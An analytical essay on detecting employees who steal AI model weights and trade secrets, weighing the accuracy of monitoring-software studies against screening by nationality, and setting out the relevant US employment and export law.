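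The Council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was better than anyone should expect from a polygraph. The index is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The tests of monitoring software below use the same index. The table gives the Council's results for two settings of the test, with the precision that follows from them.

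| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

In the sensitive setting, investigators have to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people flagged. The strict setting flags very few loyal staff, but it misses 8 of the 10 spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. The share of correct classifications is therefore nearly useless when thieves are rare, and a buyer should be suspicious of a vendor who quotes it.

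The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for screening federal employees. It noted that doctors can follow a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, but that no such test existed for the polygraph. Alerts from monitoring software are easier to check. An investigator can look up which files an engineer copied and ask her team what they were for, but has no similar way to find out why her heart rate rose during a polygraph test.

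The Council did think that polygraphs might deter spies and prompt confessions whether or not they work, because these effects depend on what people believe about the test. Monitoring may deter people too, but the detection rates below don't measure that benefit because they can't count thefts that people decided against. The risk is that managers also believe in the test and relax other precautions.

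The Energy Department later narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in the most sensitive positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. An AI company can similarly focus its monitoring on the people who can copy model weights. That group has fewer innocent people to flag, and anyone who wants to take the weights directly has to be in it or work through somebody who is.

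### ELICIT, on a working company network

Calculations like these only help if the detection and false-alarm rates are roughly right, and finding those rates requires a test. One of the most detailed tests comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. Its researchers wanted to catch people who steal information they have permission to see. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens point out in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* that access controls offer no protection against a rogue employee who needs the files for the job.

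*elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes the system that came out of this work. The researchers recorded traffic inside a large company's network for 284 days and collected more than 91 million records of people reading, searching, printing and moving files. At first, 83% of these records did not identify the user, and the researchers had to infer many of the names from activity just before and after on the same machine. They also collected job titles, projects and office locations so that the software could detect searches unrelated to a person's work.

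The software ran 76 checks on each person each day. It used estimates from three experts to combine the results into a probability that the person was a malicious insider, and flagged anyone above 50%.

To test ELICIT, the developers' colleagues played insiders on the live network. One looked for technical information about aviation that had nothing to do with the job, while another was a system administrator collecting financial data. The developers didn't know the scenarios in advance. They discarded two of the eight attempts because a wrong setting had sent the traffic past the sensors. ELICIT flagged five of the remaining six at some point, four of them on the first day. It caught the insiders on 16 of 19 days, or 84%. With so few days, the true rate could easily be 60% or 95%.

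The one insider the system never caught was taking proprietary software from an internal repository. Maloof and Stephens explain that their checks concentrated on documents and nobody had written a check for that server. This failure matters to AI and chip companies because software and design files are among the main things they need to protect.

On an average working day, ELICIT also flagged 23 innocent people out of 1,548, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% per person-day. That would be about 5,750 false alerts over a working year. Even if a real insider were active every day, fewer than 4% of all alerts would be correct.

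The researchers defended this result by noting that software looking for outside attackers may produce thousands of false alarms an hour, and that their analysts could quickly clear innocent people by checking their jobs and past activity. They also expected organisations that guard national secrets to accept many false alarms to avoid missing a spy. I expect few employees would enjoy working under these conditions, but if an analyst only has to review a summary, they can do that without contacting the employee.

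Administrative staff made up 10% of users but received 39% of the false alarms, so they were nearly six times as likely to receive one as everyone else. They handle many files and deal with many departments, as ELICIT's insiders did. A company that used these alerts as a record of trustworthiness would be penalising administrative staff for doing their jobs. Comparing them with one another should reduce the false alarms, but it would also make a thief among them harder to spot.

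The test was easier than real life in at least one respect. The people playing insiders kept their thefts apart from their ordinary work so that the researchers could separate the records afterwards, whereas a real insider may do both in the same hour.

### Separating theft from the same work done honestly

Heavy use of files could mean that an employee is stealing information or trying to meet a deadline. MITRE therefore ran experiments in which some people stole information and others did nearly identical work for an honest reason.

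*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which 61 employees each received a monitored laptop and up to ten hours over a week to research a topic. Everyone was given the same story about having money troubles. One group had to collect inside information about a contract to take to a better-paid job elsewhere, while the other was working towards a promotion. To keep participants from behaving differently because they were being watched, the researchers told them the study was a test of security software. The person running the sessions didn't know its real purpose either.

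The group that was stealing delivered 375 megabytes on average, against 69 for the honest group. Those stealing ran more searches, downloaded whatever they could find and kept whole documents, while the honest employees spent more time organising what they had found. This finding is useful because it suggests monitoring what people do with files after opening them, as well as how many they open.

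But the two averages don't give a detection rate. The thieves' average would still be high if a few of them took enormous amounts and the rest behaved like everyone else. Participants also used a separate laptop that contained none of their normal work, so the software never had to find a theft among their other activity that week.

MITRE tried again in 2021 on a live corporate network, in a study reported in *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024). MITRE had 150 employees find sensitive internal information and send it outside the company. Some believed they were supporting a government customer, and others believed they were supplying a competitor. A third group of would-be thieves had specialist knowledge of computer security. Sensors also recorded each person's activity for a week before and a week after the task.

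The researchers report that some combinations of behaviour could help distinguish the groups, and that there were no major differences between people working at home and in the office. They also write that anomaly detection and data-loss prevention "were not helpful for detecting insider risk". But the published summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to know how far to trust such a broad conclusion.

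The experiment's design may explain some of the result. Everyone in it, honest or not, was doing something unusual and sending data out, so software that recognises unusual transfers would flag them all and couldn't tell the honest from the dishonest. In a company where nobody has a legitimate reason to send model weights to an outside address, blocking the transfer works whatever the person intended. The result seems more worrying for ordinary documents, which staff send to customers and suppliers every day.

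MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes most insider-threat programmes as having tools to monitor user activity but lacking data-based indicators of what to look for.

### Staged thefts in a real company's logs

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a much larger test, with about 5,500 people at an undisclosed company. Software on their computers recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, including emails, printing and file copying. Each month, an independent team led by CERT, Carnegie Mellon's computer security centre, added staged thefts and other misconduct to the records of real employees. Only about 0.08% of person-days were affected, a far more realistic share than in most tests.

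Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, ran 484 experiments on two months of this data. Their best-known result, an accuracy index of 0.979, came from a method that compared each person's activities on a given day with the same person's other days, then scored that day by how unusual the combination of activities was.

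In October 2012, the staged insiders were active on 44 person-days. Despite its high index of 0.979, this method ranked only 2 of those days among its 50 most suspicious. To find 37 of the 44, an analyst would have had to read the top 5,000, of which more than 99% were ordinary days.

Both results are correct, because the index measures how well a method ranks the whole list, while an analyst reads only the top of it. In a month with well over 100,000 person-days, one person-day can be more suspicious than 98% of the others and still have a couple of thousand ahead of it. A company choosing a product should therefore ask how many real cases appear in the first 50 alerts, or however many its analysts can read.

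A detector with a lower index did much better by that measure. It looked for one plot, in which an ambitious employee recruits colleagues to steal parts of a product and start a competing firm. Its index for September 2012 was only 0.806, but 9 of its top 50 person-days and 43 of its top 500 were part of staged thefts. It did well partly because the independent team happened to write a similar plot. It was no help with days that didn't fit its assumptions, and it left out 33 of the month's 98 malicious days altogether.

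A security team also doesn't need to find every malicious day, because one good lead can expose the rest. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reported that the best method's first hits on two groups of conspirators in October 2012 ranked 13th and 17th out of about 150,000 person-days. An analyst can read 17 people's records in a day or two. The result is impressive because the malicious actions made up only about 0.5% of what those employees did that month, and I think it is the best evidence in these tests that monitoring can work.

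Detection results are less impressive when the method has to be chosen beforehand. Over 16 months and 54 staged cases, the best detector kept changing, and nobody could have known in advance which it would be. The researchers instead combined many detectors, which gave a monthly index between 0.75 and 0.93. This was usually close to the best single method, and a company could have used it without already knowing the answers.

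The prototype was also slow. It needed about 10 days to load a month of data from the monitoring system and another 7 to run its detectors, while CERT had found that two thirds of known insider cases develop over less than a month. Computers are faster now, but a company that reviews its logs once a month will still discover many thefts after the employee has left.

Even with all this data, Goldberg and colleagues could not measure true precision, because they assumed that every real employee was innocent. If the software had found an actual thief, they would have counted that person as a false alarm. They acknowledge that they could only measure how well the system found the staged cases.

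### Why simulated data flatters the software

Most researchers have to work with simulated logs. Carnegie Mellon's CERT publishes the standard set, in which imaginary employees send emails, visit websites and copy files, and a few carry out attacks based on real cases. It has been very useful for comparing methods, because everybody can run the same test, but scores on it are a much weaker guide to how a method will perform in a company.

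One reason is that researchers often raise the share of attacks to keep the test manageable. The software from the start of this section, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 99% at the 46% share of malicious cases in Alghamdi and colleagues' test. Its precision would fall to 48% at the 1% share in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, and to 8% in the company with 3 thieves among 3,000 staff. The comparison is rough because these tests count events or log entries rather than people, but it shows why a precision figure from one setting shouldn't be assumed to hold in another.

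The false-alarm rate is also likely to be too low, because simulated employees behave as regularly as their programmers made them. Real employees take over a sick colleague's project, move a whole archive to a new server or come in on a Sunday to use the printer. Software that has no earlier examples of such behaviour can mistake it for theft.

The attacks used in a test can also distort its results. If the same few plots appear in the training data and the test data, a detector can learn to recognise those plots without learning much about theft. Axelsson doubted some low false-alarm rates in 1999 because the developers had practised on data very similar to the test data. Even independent plots test a detector only on the behaviour they include. In the DARPA project, a detector that watched web use did badly because the staged insiders hardly used the web. Senator and colleagues concluded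 that researchers had to repeat their experiments with different kinds of theft.

Language models haven't removed these difficulties. They can read a message or a project description that older software would only have counted, which should help explain why someone needed a file. But they need realistic tests as much as any other method. Baweja and colleagues describe practical evaluation as extremely challenging, because researchers must use substitute measures that may not carry over to real use.

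A company can improve on this by asking a few trusted employees to stage thefts on its own network, as MITRE did, and counting how many the software catches and how many alerts an analyst has to read first. This gives a detection rate for the kinds of theft the company thought of. The count of false alarms is more trustworthy, since it comes from the company's real staff on ordinary days.

### How insiders come to light

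The best long-running figures on whether software or people notice a problem first are about fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly surveys investigators around the world about cases they have worked on. Its surveys have consistently found that tips uncovered around 40% of cases, more than any other method, and that employees supplied about half of the tips. Automated monitoring uncovered only a few per cent of cases.

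This is a good argument for giving employees a safe way to report concerns, but a weaker one against monitoring. Many of the organisations in such surveys may have had little monitoring. Fraud also tends to affect someone who can notice it, such as a supplier who hasn't been paid or an accountant whose figures don't add up. When somebody copies model weights, the originals stay in place and still work. Colleagues may notice that the person has become secretive or has a second job, but the logs may contain the only direct evidence of the theft.

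Tips and alerts are also more useful together. Suppose colleagues report concerns about 30% of thieves and 1% of innocent staff over a year. Only about 3% of the people reported would be thieves, a lower share than among those the software flags. But if colleagues and software make their mistakes independently, someone who attracts both a report and an alert has about a 73% chance of being a thief. A report isn't independent if the colleague already knew about the alert, so the company has a practical reason to keep its investigations quiet, besides fairness to the person under suspicion.

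Collections of insider cases, including those behind the critical-path model, have a different limitation because they cover only people who got caught. The CERT database, run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, contained more than 550 real cases of theft, sabotage and fraud by 2011 (Software Engineering Institute, 2011). If careful spies are rarely caught, a detector built from it will mostly recognise careless ones.

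Surveys of companies don't establish the base rate either. INSA repeats a finding from the firm Cybersecurity Insiders that 83% of organisations suffered at least one insider attack in the past year. Companies that sell monitoring software often pay for surveys of this kind, and they gain from alarming answers. Even if the figure is right, the base rate it implies depends on the size of the firm. An 83% chance of at least one attack would mean about 1.8 attackers a year, which is 0.06% of staff in a firm of 3,000 people but nearly 2% in a firm of 100. With identical software, precision would be about 5% in the larger firm and 62% in the smaller one.

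A company could try to measure its own base rate by investigating employees at random. But if it thoroughly checked 300 employees and found no thieves, it could only be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 in 100 were stealing. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, it would have to check about 3,000 people, the entire staff of the company in this example, and find no thieves.

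## How screening by nationality or background works, and how well it predicts

A company can screen people by background before their first day, using a passport, a CV or a search of public records, so it needs no activity logs. But this screening helps only if people with the chosen background steal more often than their colleagues, and it helps little unless they steal far more often.

### What companies check, and who does it for them

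The bluntest method is to refuse everyone of a particular nationality. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from US national laboratories (The Tribune, *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*). About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that the Energy Department couldn't vet so many people, especially as China increasingly hides their links to the Communist Party. Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails on AI, has proposed visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*) and warned about foreign nationals who already work at AI companies (Mint, *AI national security threat*).

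A company can also hire foreigners but keep them away from particular work. In June 2026 the US government forced a version of this on Anthropic by requiring a licence before any "foreign person" could use two of the company's models. Export law defines a foreign person as someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users this way, so it suspended access for all of them, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The government lifted the controls after two weeks of negotiation.

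Other employers use a birthplace or a foreign degree only to decide whom to check further. They then look for foreign ties, such as a second job at a foreign university or a place in a state recruitment programme, and much of this is in public records. Google and OpenAI had stepped up staff screening by 2024, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024). The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital had also encouraged some of the companies it invests in to do so.

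Few companies have the staff to do these searches themselves, so they buy them. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* describes how Strider Technologies, a Utah firm, gathers data on how foreign agencies approach companies, including the "talent plans" through which China recruits scientists. Strider uses the data to flag people for further screening. Trenchcoat Advisors, run by the FBI's former head of counterintelligence, Bill Priestap, advises on how foreign states use employees. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* describes AI companies hiring former intelligence officers directly. The government may also become a supplier, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the things security agencies can offer AI companies.

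After Strider flags someone, the employer can look into the person's family, foreign finances and travel, according to CTech's *Tech titans tighten security as Chinese espionage escalates*. The employer may then clear the person, ask for an explanation, restrict their access or reject them. A salary from a foreign state programme is evidence of a tie to that state, but checks on relatives and trips home will turn up something about nearly every immigrant and very little about anyone else. Searches of public records can also pick out the wrong person, because many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters, so an employer should at least confirm that a record belongs to the applicant.

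Tests of personality or finances apply to everyone, whatever their origin. A credit check may reveal debts that make someone easier to bribe, and a questionnaire may test for traits such as narcissism or deceitfulness, but candidates have reason to hide such traits. Like polygraphs, these tests also flag many more honest people than thieves, because thieves are rare. In a firm with 3 thieves among 3,000 staff, a questionnaire that flagged 30% of thieves and 10% of everyone else would flag about 300 honest employees and, on average, slightly less than one thief.

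### The argument for screening

Supporters of screening can argue that the same person becomes more likely to steal when a government can threaten his parents, and that his employer may have no way of learning about the threat. They can make this argument without believing that Chinese people are less honest than anyone else.

Lyons (2026) is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies defend themselves against economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, he said that Chinese citizens face imprisonment under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 if they don't cooperate with their government's requests. The state also puts pressure on families and uses exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country. An engineer who goes home for a funeral might therefore have to choose between giving up his employer's secrets and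 losing his freedom. Priestap similarly told the Financial Times that ties to certain countries can leave people open to exploitation even if they have no wish to harm their employer.

China also offers rewards through its talent programmes, which Lyons says pay signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more and provide housing, laboratory space and shares in a company. Recruits often don't know that the sponsor works for the state, because the approach comes as a conference invitation or a visiting post. Someone who would refuse to spy may accept such an offer, and will already have taken the money when the improper requests begin.

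A company might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one theft, because a single theft can severely damage it. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts firm, wrote control software for wind turbines and earned more than 70% of its revenue from one Chinese customer, Sinovel. In 2011 Sinovel recruited one of the firm's employees to hand over the source code, then stopped paying the firm. American Superconductor lost more than a billion dollars in market value and shrank from over 900 employees to fewer than 300.

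A large share of the people prosecuted for stealing American trade secrets were allegedly stealing them for China. Lyons believes that most thefts never reach court, so having had no trouble so far is only weak evidence that a company is safe.

Together these points justify taking Chinese espionage seriously, but they give much weaker support to screening by nationality. The intelligence law applies to every Chinese citizen, so it can't help an employer identify the few who have received a request. It also gives no reason to screen American citizens because they were born in China or have a Chinese surname, although relatives in China may expose some of them to pressure too.

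China's talent programmes also recruit widely among people who are not Chinese citizens. Lyons gives the example of Charles Lieber, an American chemist who he says received $50,000 a month from a university affiliated with the Chinese military while working at an American laboratory. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have covered Lieber, but a rule against undisclosed outside pay would have. Just Security's article adds that China has targeted leading researchers who have no ties to the country. Lyons wants lawmakers to act against the party-state, not the Chinese people, whom he calls the first victims of the system.

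### What the court records say

The share of prosecutions linked to China is the only part of the case backed by a sizeable dataset. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, Kim (2021) examined all the cases he could find under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime, and counted 190 cases against 276 defendants between 1996 and 2020. The study extends his *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), which covered 187 defendants in 136 cases up to 2015. The Committee of 100, which Guo (2021) describes as an association of prominent Chinese-American civic leaders, jointly led the 2021 study and has campaigned against profiling, but the counts come from public court files and press releases.

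Prosecutors accused 46% of the defendants of stealing for someone in China and 42% of stealing for an American person or company. Justice Department officials have given a much higher figure for China, about 80%, but it covers only "economic espionage", a narrower offence that requires a foreign beneficiary and so excludes theft for an American competitor. Only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants faced that charge, and 81% of those were of Chinese descent. The two figures are compatible, but the lower one is more relevant to a company worried about theft in general.

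Some people who steal for China aren't Chinese, so neither figure is the share of thieves that a nationality rule would catch. Court files rarely record race or citizenship, so Kim sorted the defendants by name. He counted 137 Western names (including Hispanic and Eastern European ones), 104 Chinese, 25 other Asian, 6 Arabic and 4 that were unclear. If 46% of defendants allegedly stole for China, that is about 127 people, and at least 23 of them, nearly one in five, did not have names he counted as Chinese.

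Many of the 104 defendants with Chinese names were Americans. Indictments or press releases identified 44% of them, about 46 people, as Chinese nationals. A rule against Chinese nationals would therefore have covered only about 17% of all 276 defendants. The share could be higher, since Kim presumed that anyone not identified as a foreigner was a US citizen. But even if every defendant with a Chinese name had held a Chinese passport, the rule would have missed 62% of the defendants. Some defendants may never have worked for an American employer who could screen them, since prosecutors charged 17 defendants, nearly all of Chinese descent, while they were outside the country.

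Court records also don't show how likely any given employee is to steal. Estimating that would require knowing how many Chinese nationals had access to valuable trade secrets over the same years, and nobody seems to have a good count. The general population is a poor substitute because engineers and scientists are much more likely than other Americans to come from China. If 38% of defendants and 38% of the people with access had Chinese names, a Chinese name would not help predict who steals.

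Individual cases are also little help in judging how well such screens work. A screen for Chinese nationals would have flagged Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets. It would have passed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi citizen accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, who has pleaded not guilty. A screen for foreign persons as export law defines them would also have passed him, because he is a permanent resident of the United States. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with him and tried to hire him for an AI start-up, and he had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If so, there was a tie and some odd conduct to find without screening by nationality.

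### How much depends on where investigators looked

In Kim's first study, published in 2018, people of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants before 2010 and 52% afterwards. They may have begun to steal more often, or the government may have begun to look for them. Concern about Chinese espionage was growing, and President Obama promised in 2013 that the Justice Department would do more about it. Kim acknowledges that the data cannot rule out either explanation.

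Investigators catch so few thieves that paying slightly more attention to people from one country can greatly increase that country's share of defendants. Suppose there are 1,000 thieves, 200 of them from one country. If investigators catch 3% of those 200 and 1% of the other 800, they will bring 6 cases against people from that country and 8 against everyone else. The country accounts for 20% of the thieves but 43% of the defendants, even though every defendant is guilty. Lyons estimates that prosecutors bring 10 to 20 cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents, so real catch rates may be lower than in this example.

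Prosecutions could also understate China's share, because a foreign intelligence service can train its people and help them hide, and a company that depends on the Chinese market may stay silent about a theft for fear of retaliation. Anyone who uses these figures to justify screening has to guess which bias is larger.

Case outcomes are some evidence of how prosecutors chose whom to charge. In the 2021 study, Kim classed 25% of defendants of Chinese descent as possibly innocent, compared with 11% of those with Western names. These were defendants whom a jury acquitted, whose charges were all dropped, or whose only conviction was for false statements or a similar offence that arose from the investigation itself. About one in three Asian American defendants fell into this category. Some of these people may have been guilty, since prosecutors also drop cases when a judge throws out key evidence.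 Still, the rates would probably be closer if prosecutors had required equally strong evidence against everyone.

Kim's first study suggests two reasons for the gap. Prosecutors who already picture a spy as Chinese may find ambiguous evidence more convincing when the suspect is Chinese. They may also bring charges early because they fear the suspect will leave the country. That fear seems exaggerated, since the later study found that only one of 249 defendants released on bail had fled.

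But weak cases explain only a little of the over-representation. Removing 25% of the 104 Chinese names and 11% of the 137 Western names leaves about 78 and 122 people. Chinese names then make up 39% of the two groups combined, down from 43%. If the court records misrepresent who steals, the main cause is probably the choice of whom to investigate.

News coverage distorts the picture further. The Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names but 51% of those with Western names. The releases therefore covered roughly 86 defendants with Chinese names and 70 with Western names, while the court files contained 104 and 137. An executive who gets an idea of the typical thief from the news has seen a selection in which Chinese names look like the majority.

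The China Initiative is even less useful as evidence about theft. The Justice Department ran it from 2018 to 2022 with the stated aim of countering Chinese theft of American technology, and charged 148 people, according to *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024). But Kim points out that most of the charges did not allege any attempt to steal secrets. Prosecutors typically accused academics of failing to report an affiliation in China, and the American Institute of Physics reported that a growing number of these cases were failing. Former officials told CBS News that the prosecutions were meant to deter academics from hiding such links (*Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*). That may be a reasonable aim, but alleged disclosure failures don't help a chip company predict which of its engineers will steal its designs.

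### A firm with 900 employees from country X

Even a real difference between nationalities may be of little practical use. The firm in the earlier example has 3,000 employees, 3 of whom are thieves. Say 900 employees come from country X and, to be generous to the screen, 60% of thieves do too, twice X's share of the workforce. On average, 1.8 of those 900 employees would be thieves.

A national of X then has a 0.2% chance of being a thief, compared with 0.1% for the staff as a whole and about 0.06% for staff from other countries. Nationals of X are about three and a half times as likely to steal as their colleagues, but 998 in every 1,000 of them are honest. A screen that flags all 900 will flag about 898 innocent people and miss the 40% of thieves who come from other countries.

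The 60% is invented, so the table varies it.

| Thieves who come from X | Chance that a national of X is a thief | Chance for everyone else | Innocent people flagged | Thieves missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 900 | 85% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 899 | 70% |
| 60% | 0.20% | 0.06% | 898 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.27% | 0.03% | 898 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.33% | 0% | 897 | 0% |

If X supplies 30% of thieves, the same as its share of staff, nationality does not help predict who will steal. If X supplies 15%, the firm would do better to screen everyone else. Even if every thief came from X, 299 out of 300 nationals of X would be innocent. The number of innocent people flagged hardly changes from row to row, because it depends almost entirely on how many people from X the firm employs.

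The monitoring software in the previous section flagged about 33 people, including 2.7 of the 3 thieves. The nationality screen flags 900 people, including 1.8 of the thieves. By Bayes' rule, an alert from the software multiplied the odds that someone was a thief by 90, while a passport from X multiplies them by 2. A random selection of 900 people would include 0.9 thieves on average, so the screen includes only 0.9 more than chance.

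On these assumptions, refusing to hire people from X would reduce theft. If the firm filled those 900 jobs with people from elsewhere who stole at the same rate as its other staff, it could expect about 1.7 thieves a year instead of 3. It would have turned away about 700 people for each thief avoided. This also assumes that the foreign state does not respond. A competent intelligence service that knew the firm hired nobody from X would presumably approach people of other nationalities, which would remove some of the benefit.

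The firm could also use nationality to decide which alerts to check first, rather than which staff to screen. Among the 33 people flagged by the software, about 15% of those from X would be thieves, compared with 5% of the others. An analyst with time for only ten cases would catch more thieves by starting with nationals of X. This is probably the best statistical argument for using nationality. But an analyst with time for all 33 doesn't need it, and can learn much more by asking why someone needed the files. An analyst who checked only the nationals of X would also miss 40% of the flagged thieves. Thieves from other countries would soon have less reason to fear being caught, and honest employees from X would be questioned whenever they worked late.

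### The costs of suspecting the wrong people

Gang Chen, a US citizen and engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the academics prosecuted under the China Initiative. Police handcuffed and jailed him. Prosecutors accused him of not fully disclosing his ties to China in research grant applications, and charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. In January 2022 prosecutors decided they couldn't prove their case, and a judge dismissed the charges. Chen said his family had gone through "a living hell" for 371 days, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

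Another professor, Anming Hu, was acquitted. The Wire China reported that his case and the protests over Chen's seemed to be a turning point, when American universities began to question the programme in public. MIT had told its staff that it would pay for Chen's defence. An engineer under suspicion at a company may have no such help, since the company is likely to be the accuser.

Some mistaken cases began with evidence that a specialist could have explained. In 2015 armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the head of Temple University's physics department, for allegedly sending China the plans of a secret device called a pocket heater. The plans showed a different device, whose patent anyone could look up. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but by then the university had put Xi on leave, removed him as department head and barred him from speaking to certain colleagues. A company investigator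 who already suspects an employee because of where he was born can misread technical evidence in the same way.

Such cases also make people less willing to talk. Investigators wrongly suspected Sherry Chen, a naturalised American, of taking flood data for a former colleague in China. When they asked when she had last seen a former classmate, she replied, "I think, 2011". It had been 2012. Prosecutors charged her with making a false statement, among other things. They later dropped the whole case, but her supervisors fired her anyway. Kim argues in the first study that prosecutions like this teach loyal employees to avoid investigators, which makes real spies harder to find.

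Screening by nationality could do a company serious harm, because colleagues are often the first to notice that something is wrong. An employee who hears an odd request from a compatriot may keep quiet to avoid confirming what the company already seems to think of them both. The person under pressure has even more reason to stay silent. Lyons wants a Chinese researcher who faces coercion to be able to report it and receive protection. But in a company that removes people from projects over their relatives abroad, an engineer who reported that police had visited his parents would be giving the company a reason to remove him. If he stayed silent, the company would lose its best chance of learning about the threat before any files were taken.

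Screening also loses companies recruits, and much of the talent in AI is foreign. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Just Security's article cites both figures and notes that AI companies don't publish their own. A lab that rejected anyone with a Chinese degree would rule out more than a third of the people who publish at the top conferences.

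Some of those people would go to competitors, and some would go to China, which is recruiting them. A screen meant to protect American technology can therefore send abroad the people who know how to make it. The United States has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, worked for the American side in the Second World War. In the 1950s officials accused him of Communist sympathies, though they never charged him with a crime. He went back to China in 1955 and built up its rocket programme.

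According to CTech's report, suspicion based on origin can damage morale and lead employees to leave for companies that don't treat them as potential spies. These losses are hard to count, and a security department can easily ignore them because it is held responsible for thefts but not for resignations.

### Whether a few posts are different

A supporter of screening could accept all of this and still want it for a few jobs, such as those that let someone copy a frontier model's weights. In the firm above, the risk from a national of X is about 0.14 percentage points a year higher than from anyone else. If a theft cost $1 billion, roughly what American Superconductor's shareholders lost, that difference would add about $1.4 million a year to the expected loss for each post, which is a serious sum. Turning down a candidate for one of 20 such posts also does less harm than putting 900 people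 under suspicion, especially if the candidate can do other work at the company.

The argument is sound within limits, but it relies heavily on the invented 60%. If X accounts for the same share of thieves as of staff, the $1.4 million drops to zero. The argument also doesn't apply to the rest of the workforce, because most employees have no access to anything worth a billion dollars.

With only 20 posts, the company can also examine everyone in them properly, which removes most of the reason for using nationality as a shortcut. Just Security's article proposes checks that become stricter as the possible harm increases, and that cover continuing business, payments and contact with foreign officials instead of relying on a passport. Such a review could find an American with an undisclosed salary from a Chinese university and clear a Chinese engineer with no such connection. It will miss well-hidden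 ties, as the senators who want a ban point out, and it can't remove the risk that a government will later threaten someone's family.

The better protection against that risk is to ensure that no one in the post can copy the weights single-handedly, since someone who can't deliver them is less useful to a blackmailer. Without such a control, the expected loss is about $2 million a year from a national of X and $570,000 from anyone else. A control that stopped nine thefts out of ten would reduce the figure for the national of X to $200,000.

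## What the law forbids, permits and demands

A company that kept nationals of country X out of those 20 posts would probably break American employment law, unless a government rule required it to. But export law can require a licence before a foreign employee sees certain technology, depending on the employee's citizenship. The company may therefore have to disregard an engineer's national origin when it hires her, but ask about her citizenship before giving her access to that technology.

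### Origin and citizenship in hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race or national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. It covers assignments and promotions as well as hiring. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm, but the harm need not be significant. An engineer could therefore have a case if her company moved her off the model-weights team because she was born in China, even if her salary stayed the same.

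Title VII allows an employer to prefer American citizens unless the preference is a cover for discrimination by national origin. But 8 USC 1324b, a section of immigration law, forbids employers with more than three staff to reject or dismiss people over their citizenship status. It protects only US citizens, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents, so a company can usually refuse to hire anyone who needs a work visa. A company that sponsors visas for French and Indian engineers but never for Chinese ones, however, risks a claim under Title VII.

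Export law uses section 1324b to define a foreign person, so anyone that section protects can see export-controlled technology without a licence. The table applies the three sets of rules to four candidates from China.

| Candidate | Section 1324b protects against citizenship rules | Title VII protects against origin rules | Export licence may be necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | Yes | Yes | No |
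| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | Usually | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen with asylum in the US | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | No | Yes | Yes |

Both statutes make exceptions for security, but only when the government imposes the requirement. A company whose defence contract requires cleared staff can insist on a clearance for that work. The company's own fear of espionage, even if reasonable, doesn't entitle it to bar Chinese nationals from its commercial research team.

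A neutral rule can also break Title VII if it burdens one group more than others and the employer can't show a business need for it. Monitoring software that keeps flagging midnight calls to Asia might be an example. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

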